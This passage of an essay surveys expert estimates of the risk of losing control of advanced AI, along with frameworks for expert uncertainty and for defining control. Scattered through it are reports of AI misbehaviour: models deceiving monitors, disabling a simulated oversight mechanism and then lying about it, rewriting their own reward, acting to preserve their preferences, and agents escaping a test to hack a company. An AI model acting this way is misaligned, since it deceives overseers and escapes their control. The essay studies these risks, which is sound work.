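# Uncertainty and perceived controllability in expert judgements of the risk of losing control of advanced AI

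## What experts are asked about losing control of AI

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. There are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood, so journalists, survey researchers and governments ask experts for a probability. The public usually sees a single number.

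An expert's estimate of the probability of losing control of advanced AI doesn't show how unsure the expert is, or how far the expert thinks people could still prevent or reverse the outcome. Suppose two experts both say 10%. The first thinks that if advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, more research and stricter rules will hardly change the result. The second thinks that a serious effort would remove most of the danger, and says 10% mainly because she doubts that anyone will make the effort in time. A minister who consulted both would hear very different advice. The two may also differ in how firmly they hold their estimates. One might stand by 10% after years of thought, while the other would move to 2% or 40% after reading one good paper.

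### What counts as loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the definition.

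The clause about regaining control narrows the term considerably. A chatbot that threatens a user is misbehaving, but this is not loss of control if its operator can switch it off. Anyone who forecasts loss of control is therefore also forecasting a failure that people could not easily undo, though they may still think people could have prevented it.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor them or by copying themselves to other computers. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer manage without it, even though no system resists them. A bank, for example, might find that none of its staff still knows how to judge a loan. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind. Most publicly stated estimates also seem to be about active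 loss of control, although the people who give them seldom say so.

On their account, active loss of control requires three things at once. The systems must have the necessary capabilities, such as hiding their actions from monitors and carrying out long plans. They must also have a propensity to use those capabilities against people's intentions. Somebody might instruct them to, or they might be misaligned, meaning that their behaviour tends to conflict with what developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Finally, people must deploy the systems where they have the access and permissions to do damage. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to replicate itself that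 a customer-service chatbot lacks.

People might intervene at each of these points, which affects how to read expert opinion. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They report that some experts find even human extinction plausible while others find such outcomes implausible, and that the sceptics argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Both arguments lead to a low estimate, but the second depends on what people can do, so somebody who held it might raise their estimate sharply on learning that companies had stopped monitoring.

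Their evidence ends in December 2025. They judged then that existing systems could not cause loss of control, and that researchers had seen the relevant behaviours only in rudimentary form, in laboratories. For example, one model told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. The judgement about laboratories is now out of date, because hundreds of agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test have since escaped confinement and hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face, an incident mentioned in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. The escape affected a real company outside the laboratory, but it is not yet loss of control as defined, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

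Researchers have not settled on how to estimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues include detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation among the gaps in the evidence, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority.

### The terms behind the number

The probability that an expert gives is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Someone who says there is a 70% chance that a friend will turn up for dinner is reporting a belief, and need not have counted how often the friend came in the past. One traditional way to interpret these numbers is through bets. A person who believes in an event to degree 10% should regard £1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it happens. This test fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left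 to collect the winnings or hold forecasters to their estimates. Forecasters also have no past frequencies of human extinction to start from.

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people's estimates may therefore refer to different outcomes. P(doom) also differs from the probability of losing control of AI. People could cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI system as a weapon, and a loss of control could in principle stop short of catastrophe.

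*Aleatory uncertainty* is uncertainty due to chance, such as the next throw of a fair die, and it remains however much anyone knows about the process. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to lack of knowledge, and better evidence could reduce it. An example is a die that has already landed but is hidden under a cup. A player would give a six one chance in six in both cases, but could settle the second by lifting the cup. Much of the uncertainty about AI appears to be epistemic. Researchers could in principle find out whether a given training method leaves a system with goals that nobody intended, even if they cannot do so today. Some uncertainty due to chance would remain, such as whether the engineer on duty happens to notice an odd entry in a log.

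*Actual controllability* is how far people can prevent, limit or reverse an outcome. *Perceived controllability* is how far someone believes people can do so. Asking experts about AI can only measure perceived controllability, which may differ from actual controllability. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed may feel fully in control on an empty motorway until they need to stop. AI experts could similarly overestimate control by trusting an off switch that a capable system would disable, or underestimate it by thinking a problem is hopeless when ten more years of research would solve it.

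How controllable an expert thinks advanced AI is can depend heavily on when people act. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told CNN, according to Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, that if a system were as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chickens, the question would be how to make sure beforehand that it did not want to harm anyone, rather than how to stop it. Hinton thus sees some control at the early stage and very little at the late one, a difference that a single rating of "controllability" would hide.

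### Who answers

Four groups usually answer as experts. Machine-learning researchers build and study the systems and know best what current methods can do, but few of them work on catastrophes. Safety researchers work on catastrophes and have thought through more of the ways control could fail. But many of them presumably chose the field because they already thought the risk was large, so a high average estimate among them is partly due to self-selection.

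Forecasters offer a track record of predictions rather than expertise in a particular subject. They have predicted elections, wars or prices often enough for others to check whether the events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. It is not yet known whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event. Risk analysts estimate the likelihood of rare accidents in places such as nuclear power stations by breaking an accident down into a chain of smaller failures and estimating each one. This works well where engineers have failure data for the parts, but such data hardly exist for AI systems.

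So there is good reason to consult each group, but none has a track record of predicting loss of control of AI. Bengio and colleagues drew on several kinds of expertise, including forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Heads of AI companies also appear regularly in lists of p(doom) figures. Some are trained researchers, and all have a commercial stake in the answer.

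### The public figures

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability below 0.01% in April 2024, near the bottom of the range. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said 20% in July 2023. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said 25% in September 2025, and his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said more than 10% in September 2026. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said about 50% in the spring of 2023. The safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy is near the top, with 99.99% in the list that Axios published in September 2026, which is about ten thousand times the lowest figure.

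Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some of it comes from people answering different questions. One difference between the questions is the outcome. Bengio's 20% covered people using the technology against humanity as well as AI turning against humanity. Christiano's 50% was for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way. He put the probability of an AI takeover at only about 20%, so quoting the 50% as his probability of losing control more than doubles his estimate.

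The estimates also cover different time spans. Hubinger's covers roughly the next decade, Christiano's covers the ten years after powerful AI is built, and many others specify no period.

A forecast's assumed conditions are the hardest part to see. A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens, as when a commuter puts the chance of being late at 5% provided that the train runs. Christiano's figure is conditional on powerful AI existing. Forecasters can also make assumptions about human effort, but they seldom state them. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton attributed LeCun's low estimate to LeCun's belief that people will build the systems to be obedient and will always stay in control. If Hinton described his friend's view correctly, LeCun's figure already assumes successful control, and readers can infer little from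 it about the risk he would expect if developers made no effort at control. *Residual risk* is the probability of catastrophe that would remain under a serious control effort, and *avoidable risk* is the probability without such an effort minus the residual risk. Hardly any public p(doom) figures come with an estimate of either.

Hinton's statements show how far one person's numbers can shift without any clear change of mind. When a CBS interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and placed it between 0 and 100 percent, as the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records. In June 2024 he gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view, which allows for what other people think. In 2025 he gave 10–20% for AI taking over, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like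 a cute tiger cub*. On 9 September 2026 the BBC asked him about a forecast that put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%, and he said 10% did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Killing everyone within ten years is a much narrower outcome than taking over at some point, so giving it the same probability would, if anything, suggest that he had grown more alarmed since 2025.

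Hinton himself warns against reading much into the numbers. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, as quoted by Axios, adding that such people are passing on a gut feeling. But he thinks some numbers are plainly wrong. In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* he calls it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and in the Nobel Prize organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* he is equally critical of people who are sure that AI will take over. In an interview reported by Fortune, he went further and claimed that pretty much all experts would put the chance of a takeover between 1% and 99%. Published estimates don't support this claim, at least for catastrophe in general, since LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures both fall outside that range.

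Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, objects that Hinton's 10–20% estimate rests on neither science nor research, that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it, and that such predictions do harm, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika. He is right that no body of data supports the figure, but none supports a figure near zero either, so his objection does not favour the reassuring answer over the alarming one. Hinton replies that he is not predicting a particular event. He told the Guardian in October 2026, in remarks that Common Dreams reproduces, that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives a number to convey that the risk is serious. The comparison is a good reason for caution but a less apt account of what he knows, because a bus company could check a 10% crash rate against its records.

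## How unsure an expert is about a stated probability

An expert's uncertainty about a probability is different from the probability itself, from disagreement between experts, and from chance in the world, although people use the word "uncertainty" for all of these.

Two experts who both say 10% agree on the probability, even if one would stand by it and the other expects a decisive experiment to move her to either 2% or 40%. If instead one expert says 1%, another says 19%, and neither would change their estimate, the average is still 10%, but all the spread comes from disagreement. Even if the experts settled everything else, the outcome could still depend partly on chance.

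A survey that asks each expert for one number can show how much the experts disagree, but not how unsure each one is. If they had all read the same few papers, they might all say 10% despite being very unsure, and their answers would look like a solid consensus.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes measuring an expert's ignorance directly. He gives the example of someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. The problem is how strongly this person should expect a star on the next roll.

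Lohn gives three answers, each to a slightly different question. *Belief* is the support that the evidence gives a claim. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so Belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the support against the claim. Two faces are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The probability lies between the two, and Lohn puts it at 1/3 because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die that the person hasn't seen. If they looked at every face, all three answers would be the same number, though the roll would still be random.

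Ordinary probability can't represent this gap, because any probability not assigned to a claim must be assigned to its negation. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but the other 0.2 doesn't support his innocence, because an unreliable accusation isn't evidence of either guilt or innocence.

For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn sets ignorance aside and asks what share of the remaining certainty favours catastrophe:

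p = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability, so a minister who asked only for a probability could not tell a well-informed expert from an ignorant one. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) is 25%. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) is also 25%. Belief and Plausibility are both 25% for the first expert, but 0.1% and 99.7% for the second.

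The match depends on Lohn's formula, a convention he sets out in a footnote. Another common convention splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which leaves the well-informed expert at 25% but moves the ignorant one to 49.9%. Lohn's formula also gives an absurd result when an expert sees no evidence against catastrophe. It turns the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] into a probability of 100%, even though the expert admits to a great deal of ignorance.

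So it is risky to convert between triplets and probabilities, and better to ask experts for both, which is roughly what Lohn recommends. Policymakers would still ask for the probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give C and N, and the remainder is ignorance.

The extra questions could also change what a disagreement seems to be about. Lohn takes two probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 0.1% from the sceptical group and 25% from the concerned group, and shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then agree on how much evidence there is for catastrophe but disagree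 on how much there is against it. Nobody asked them for triplets, so this is only an arithmetical possibility.

### Combining experts who are unsure

Policymakers usually consult several experts, and the combined estimate can depend heavily on how much each expert admits to not knowing. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20% certain. The remaining 85% and 80% could be ignorance, certainty that there will be no catastrophe, or a mixture of the two.

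If the remainder is all ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. Lohn treats the experts as independent sources, so their combined weight on ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Combined Belief is therefore 0.32, which is higher than either expert's individual Belief.

If each expert's remaining weight is all evidence against catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's opposes it. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, with no ignorance. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

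Estimates of 15% and 20% can reasonably combine to 4%, lower than either, if the experts are independent. Each has then found separate evidence against catastrophe, and the two findings together are stronger than either alone. But experts on AI often draw on the same papers, and both rules would then count the same evidence twice. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which takes a kind of average of the experts' triplets. With two experts, it takes the square root of the product of each pair of matching entries, then rescales the results to add up to one.

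An analyst may also trust the experts only partly. In Lohn's intermediate case, the analyst treats each expert as 30% reliable, which multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the remaining 70% of each to ignorance. The table shows how much the combined result varies even though the experts' stated certainties stay at 15% and 20%.

| What the analyst assumes about the experts | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
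|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, and they share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

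Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when experts conflict. Lohn cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) on such paradoxes. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with weight 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the remaining weight, which represents conflict between the doctors, and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

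Much of the problem comes from treating both doctors as infallible. If the analyst treats each as 90% reliable, the same rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to the tumour. But the problem would be just as bad with some public estimates of AI risk. Suppose that LeCun's estimate were exactly 0.01%, that Yampolskiy's 99.99% referred to the same outcome, and that neither man admitted any ignorance. Dempster's rule would combine their estimates into a probability of 50% with no ignorance. Yager's rule would put ignorance at 99.98%, which is a much better description of what a listener learns from two experts who flatly contradict each other.

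Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results and that none is best in every case. He concedes that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to estimate as probability, because all three quantify something nobody knows. Experts may even estimate them less accurately, because they have had more practice with probabilities. His main defence is that Belief and Plausibility make it easier to think and talk about risk. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach, grants that it fits the way people summarise what they observe. It is too early to say whether the approach helps in practice, because Lohn knew of no work that had applied it to AI risk.

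### A distribution over the probability

Experts can also express their uncertainty within probability theory, by assigning probabilities to several values that the probability might take. If the earlier expert, who says 10% but might move to 2% or 40%, is consistent, then 10% must be the average of those two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Otherwise she would expect the evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction, and she should already have moved it. She must therefore think there is about a 79% chance of ending up at 2% and a 21% chance of ending up at 40%.

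The *mean* of this distribution is 10%, but its *median*, the value in the middle, is 2%. The expert can therefore truthfully say that the risk is 10% and that she will probably come to think it is 2%. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that the evidence seldom justifies. This criticism of the exact shape is fair, but even a rough distribution shows that the mean and median can be far apart.

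Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, entered in a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, emphasises this gap. Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six conditions. People must have strong incentives to build advanced AI, and it must be harder to build systems that share human aims than systems that only seem to. No one can have deliberately set the AI a catastrophic task, since Bates was interested only in AI that is out of control. The AI must then get the chance to do a lot of damage, disempower nearly all of humanity, and in doing so cause an existential catastrophe.

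Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps, given the steps before it. Their average answers ranged from 57% for the disempowerment of humanity to 97% for the incentives. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

Bates then varied the inputs in 5,000 simulation runs. Each run picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, while around one in 20 was 50% or higher. The results cluster at the low end because a single low answer lowers the whole product and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change that.

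Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, but the mean of the runs was perhaps around 15%. The mean had to be fairly high because, when inputs are independent, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, which was 18.7%. Varying the inputs therefore gives a low median but a mean not much lower than the result of simple multiplication.

The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is a geometric mean rather than an arithmetic mean or a median. A geometric mean multiplies all the results together and takes the appropriate root, so very low results pull it down sharply. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify using such an average over possible worlds as a subjective probability. Another answered that it is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally good forecasters, with exceptions. The first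 reader was right to ask, because the geometric mean can be well below the overall risk. Someone with a 79% chance of facing a 2% risk and a 21% chance of facing a 40% risk faces a 10% risk overall, but the geometric mean is just under 4% and would be a bad guide for a bet.

The spread in Bates's results measures disagreement among respondents. The survey had no way for respondents to say how unsure they were, so the runs differ only because respondents gave different answers. The distribution shows how the estimate would vary if nobody knew which respondent to trust on each step. An individual respondent could have been much more or much less certain than the distribution suggests.

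The simulation also assumes that each person's answers to different questions are independent. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Some correlation is likely, because someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align will probably also think they will be hard to stop. Suppose half of the respondents answer 90% to two questions and the other half answer 10% to both. If a simulation draws the answers independently, the product of the two answers is 81%, 9% or 1%, with a mean of 25%. If it keeps each person's answers together, the product is 81% half of the time and 1% the other half, and the mean rises to 41%.

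Positive correlation would therefore make Bates's method understate the mean risk, which may have happened in the survey. When Bates asked directly for the overall probability of catastrophe, the answers averaged 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. But people may simply answer a direct question differently.

The result also depends on who answers. When the runs used only the answers of the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, about 35–40% fell below 3%, which implies that the risk is probably above 3%. Bates's essay makes a strong case that the average of a set of forecasts can hide a large chance of a small risk and a small chance of a very large one. It gives much weaker support for any particular low number.

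### When uncertainty about a probability matters

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty as probability, have a strong objection to reporting more than one number. They argue that only the mean matters for a single choice. Suppose a government must decide today whether to spend £5 billion on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a £100 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 5%. An expert who is firm at 10% expects a loss of £10 billion without it. An expert who gives 79% weight to a probability of 2% and 21% weight to a probability of 40% expects a loss of 0.79 × £2 billion plus 0.21 × £40 billion, which is also about £10 billion. Both should recommend the safeguard equally strongly. The argument also applies to outcomes that are not sums of money, such as human extinction, if the decision-maker weighs them by their probabilities.

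A Bayesian would make the same objection to triplets. The government needs some basis for deciding whether to buy, and an expert who reports 99.6% ignorance hasn't yet provided one.

The argument is sound for a choice that nobody can postpone or revise, but most choices about AI can be postponed or revised. If the government could first commission a study that would settle whether the probability was 2% or 40%, it would cancel the safeguard in one case and buy it in the other. The study could therefore be worth paying for, provided the disaster didn't strike before it was finished. To the firm expert, the same study would be a waste of money. Bayesians accept this, because in their theory, too, information is valuable when it could change a decision.

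Experts should therefore report how far their estimates might move. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise figure together with its *resilience*. For example, a forecaster could say 0.37 and add that an hour's thought would probably shift it up or down by a factor of two. Lewis prefers this to vague phrases such as "fairly unlikely", which convey neither the forecaster's precise best guess nor how unsure they are of it. Resilience also fits easily into Bayesian theory, since it describes how the forecaster expects to update.

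The economist Daniel Ellsberg offered a more radical challenge in 1961. He imagined an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black has a probability below 1/3, while the second implies that yellow does, which would put black above 1/3. These people seem to dislike *ambiguity* (not knowing the odds) as well as the chance of losing.

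Ellsberg thought that such preferences could be reasonable. Bayesians reply that they are inconsistent, because someone who holds them treats black as scarce in one bet and yellow in the other, and the two can't both be scarce in the same urn. Defenders of ambiguity aversion answer that the evidence doesn't favour any mixture over another, so it is sensible to be careful in both bets. Philosophers and economists still disagree.

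The dispute could affect policy on AI. One cautious rule is to judge each option by the worst probability that the evidence leaves open. A government that followed this rule would treat the torn expert's risk as 40% and pay up to £40 billion for the safeguard instead of about £10 billion. But disliking ambiguity doesn't always favour more safety measures, because acting can have unknown odds too. It may be unclear whether a safeguard will work, or how many medical advances a ban on advanced AI would delay.

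A high Plausibility of catastrophe has a similar weakness when used as an argument for action. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibilities of catastrophe, which may motivate more aggressive policy, but ignorance also raises the Plausibility of good outcomes. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the Plausibility is 99.7% for catastrophe and 99.9% for no catastrophe.

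### Why so much is unknown about loss of control

Experiments have begun to measure some of the chance involved in AI behaviour. Lohn mentions evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. This evidence does not show when a model would start to deceive people outside a laboratory or how society would respond, so experts have to use their judgement on both questions.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how good the experimental evidence is. They cover only active loss of control, which they define more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, as developers losing the ability to reliably predict or steer a system. They looked at 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that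 matched the intended one only during training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour), self-preservation, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) and strategic deception.

Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and produced results that would carry over to real use. They settled differences by majority vote. If a study's evidence was insufficient on any of these points, they labelled the result "speculative". If the evidence mostly called for caution, they labelled the result "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the evidence pointed. Only results with mostly reasonable scores could count as "highly" plausible or implausible.

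The review rated six of the eight properties as weakly plausible. It rated autonomous replication as speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. It rated situational awareness as weakly implausible, partly because the strongest study in the review found that models failed tests of it. No study received a reasonable score for how well its findings carry over to real use.

It is hard to tell from individual experiments how often a system in ordinary use would behave as the tested models did. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat. Some models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training didn't remove the behaviour. But this happened in fewer than 1% of trials, and only after a training sequence that might never arise in practice. In work on self-preservation,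 models acted to protect their existing preferences, but did so much less when researchers removed explicit information that someone planned to change them.

"Weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean the risk is low. Their low ratings mostly reflect immature evaluation methods rather than studies that looked for danger and found none. A property needs positive evidence to count as weakly plausible in their review, whereas Lohn's Plausibility rises when evidence against a claim is missing. In Lohn's terms, weak experiments should add little to either C or N, so most of an expert's triplet would remain ignorance.

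The ratings are also uncertain. With stricter marking, six of the eight properties would be rated speculative, while with more generous marking, agency and strategic deception would be rated highly plausible. The choice of studies may also make the evidence of danger look stronger than it is, because the researchers favoured influential papers, and striking results attract more attention than null results. But the review may understate what newer systems can do, because it covers only models available up to mid-2025, and the researchers stopped searching for studies in August 2025, long before the Hugging Face hack.

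Better experiments should reduce this ignorance, and they could move expert estimates up or down. But there may be a limit to how much researchers can learn from them. The most realistic test of whether an AI system would copy itself across the internet and resist removal is to give it the chance, which no responsible researcher would do.

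## What it means to judge AI systems controllable

An expert who calls advanced AI controllable might mean that control is possible in principle, that engineers know how to achieve it, that companies and states will make the effort, or that people could notice a failure and reverse it. An expert can accept one of these claims and reject another without contradiction. The expert might also have a particular controller in mind, such as the company that built the system.

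### Where an expert can say yes and then no

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, thought that AI could be controlled but that probably nobody would get around to solving the problem in time. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes him as saying that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if researchers had 200 years and no penalty for failing. If a survey had asked him only whether AI is controllable in principle, his answer would have made him look like an optimist.

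Methods can also exist without anyone using them. Suppose that having a human reviewer approve every action of an AI system would keep it safe but make it ten times slower. An expert might trust this method and still expect companies to drop it as soon as a competitor did. The researcher Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, put the probability that AI systems will share their operators' goals at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for other people's views. One of his reasons was that people would probably spend heavily on the problem once it became obviously serious. Someone who agreed with Baumann about the engineering but not about this forecast of human behaviour would give a lower figure.

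Even good, widely used methods could fail without anyone noticing. For example, an AI system that writes software for electricity companies might leave small security flaws in it. One expert might expect engineers to find the flaws but not to remove them from thousands of installations before someone exploits them. Another might expect a quick repair, but only if someone found the flaws.

Whether AI counts as controllable also depends on who is meant to control it. Baumann's estimate was about alignment with operators, so a system that faithfully served a dictator would count as a success. Even if each developer could control its own systems, that would not amount to control of AI as a whole. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that somebody could remove the safety features from a program that engineers had proved safe and then release it.

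Experts may even disagree about how much say people need for an AI system to count as controllable. Yampolskiy illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car. If a passenger tells the car to stop, under *explicit* control it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. The list also includes *delegated* control, in which the AI is in charge. The car takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that a workout would do them good.

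### Two definitions of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticise researchers for discussing loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count as control either, because an honest player can't do it reliably.

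On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for a range of responses wide enough to cope with the problems that arise. The people and systems involved must also have goals compatible enough for them to work together.

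Under this definition, loss of control is much more common. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. Judges may become unable to reach sound verdicts even though no AI system has taken over the court. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. When Air Canada's chatbot offered discounts against company policy, the airline lost some control over its prices but presumably kept control of its aircraft.

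Safety engineers have an older account, *System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries. In STAMP, people have lost control when a system no longer operates within its safety constraints. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STAMP and its method for finding hazards, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), to AI.

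Leveson holds that a controller needs a goal, a model of the process, feedback and the means to act. For example, an employee might supervise AI agents that pay a company's invoices. Her goal is to prevent unauthorised payments, her model is her understanding of how the agents behave, her feedback is a payment log, and her means of acting is a button that blocks payments. If the company installs a new version of the agents without telling her, her model is out of date. She may then miss an unauthorised payment even though the log and the button work. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can likewise operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to an accident.

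Both accounts include a feedback loop, but they treat goals differently. STAMP analysts start from a set of losses to avoid, while Chin and colleagues make choosing and changing goals part of control. Suppose an AI system runs a national electricity grid within its safety limits for years, but the government can no longer change which customers get power first in a shortage. The grid is under control in STAMP terms, but the government has lost some control over it by Chin and colleagues' account.

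Neither definition requires the loss of control to be permanent, whereas the definition of Bengio and colleagues nearly does. Under either one, an expert could therefore say that people have already lost control of AI in some respects and still put the probability of an irrecoverable loss at 1%.

STAMP is useful for asking experts which part of the control loop they expect to fail, but less helpful for asking whether anyone could control a system far more capable than people. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not address alignment, and they leave open whether it can be applied to artificial general intelligence. Engineers usually worry about gauges that break, but a misaligned system might deliberately give its monitors false readings.

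### Does a theorem rule out control?

Some researchers claim that control is impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) base their argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of the checker's answer.

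Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a checker can tell whether any given program will harm people. They then construct a program that runs another program and harms people only after that program halts. The combined program is harmful exactly when the inner program halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

This part of the argument is valid even if we assume a precise definition of "harm". But it takes several more premises to conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence (an AI system far more intelligent than any human).

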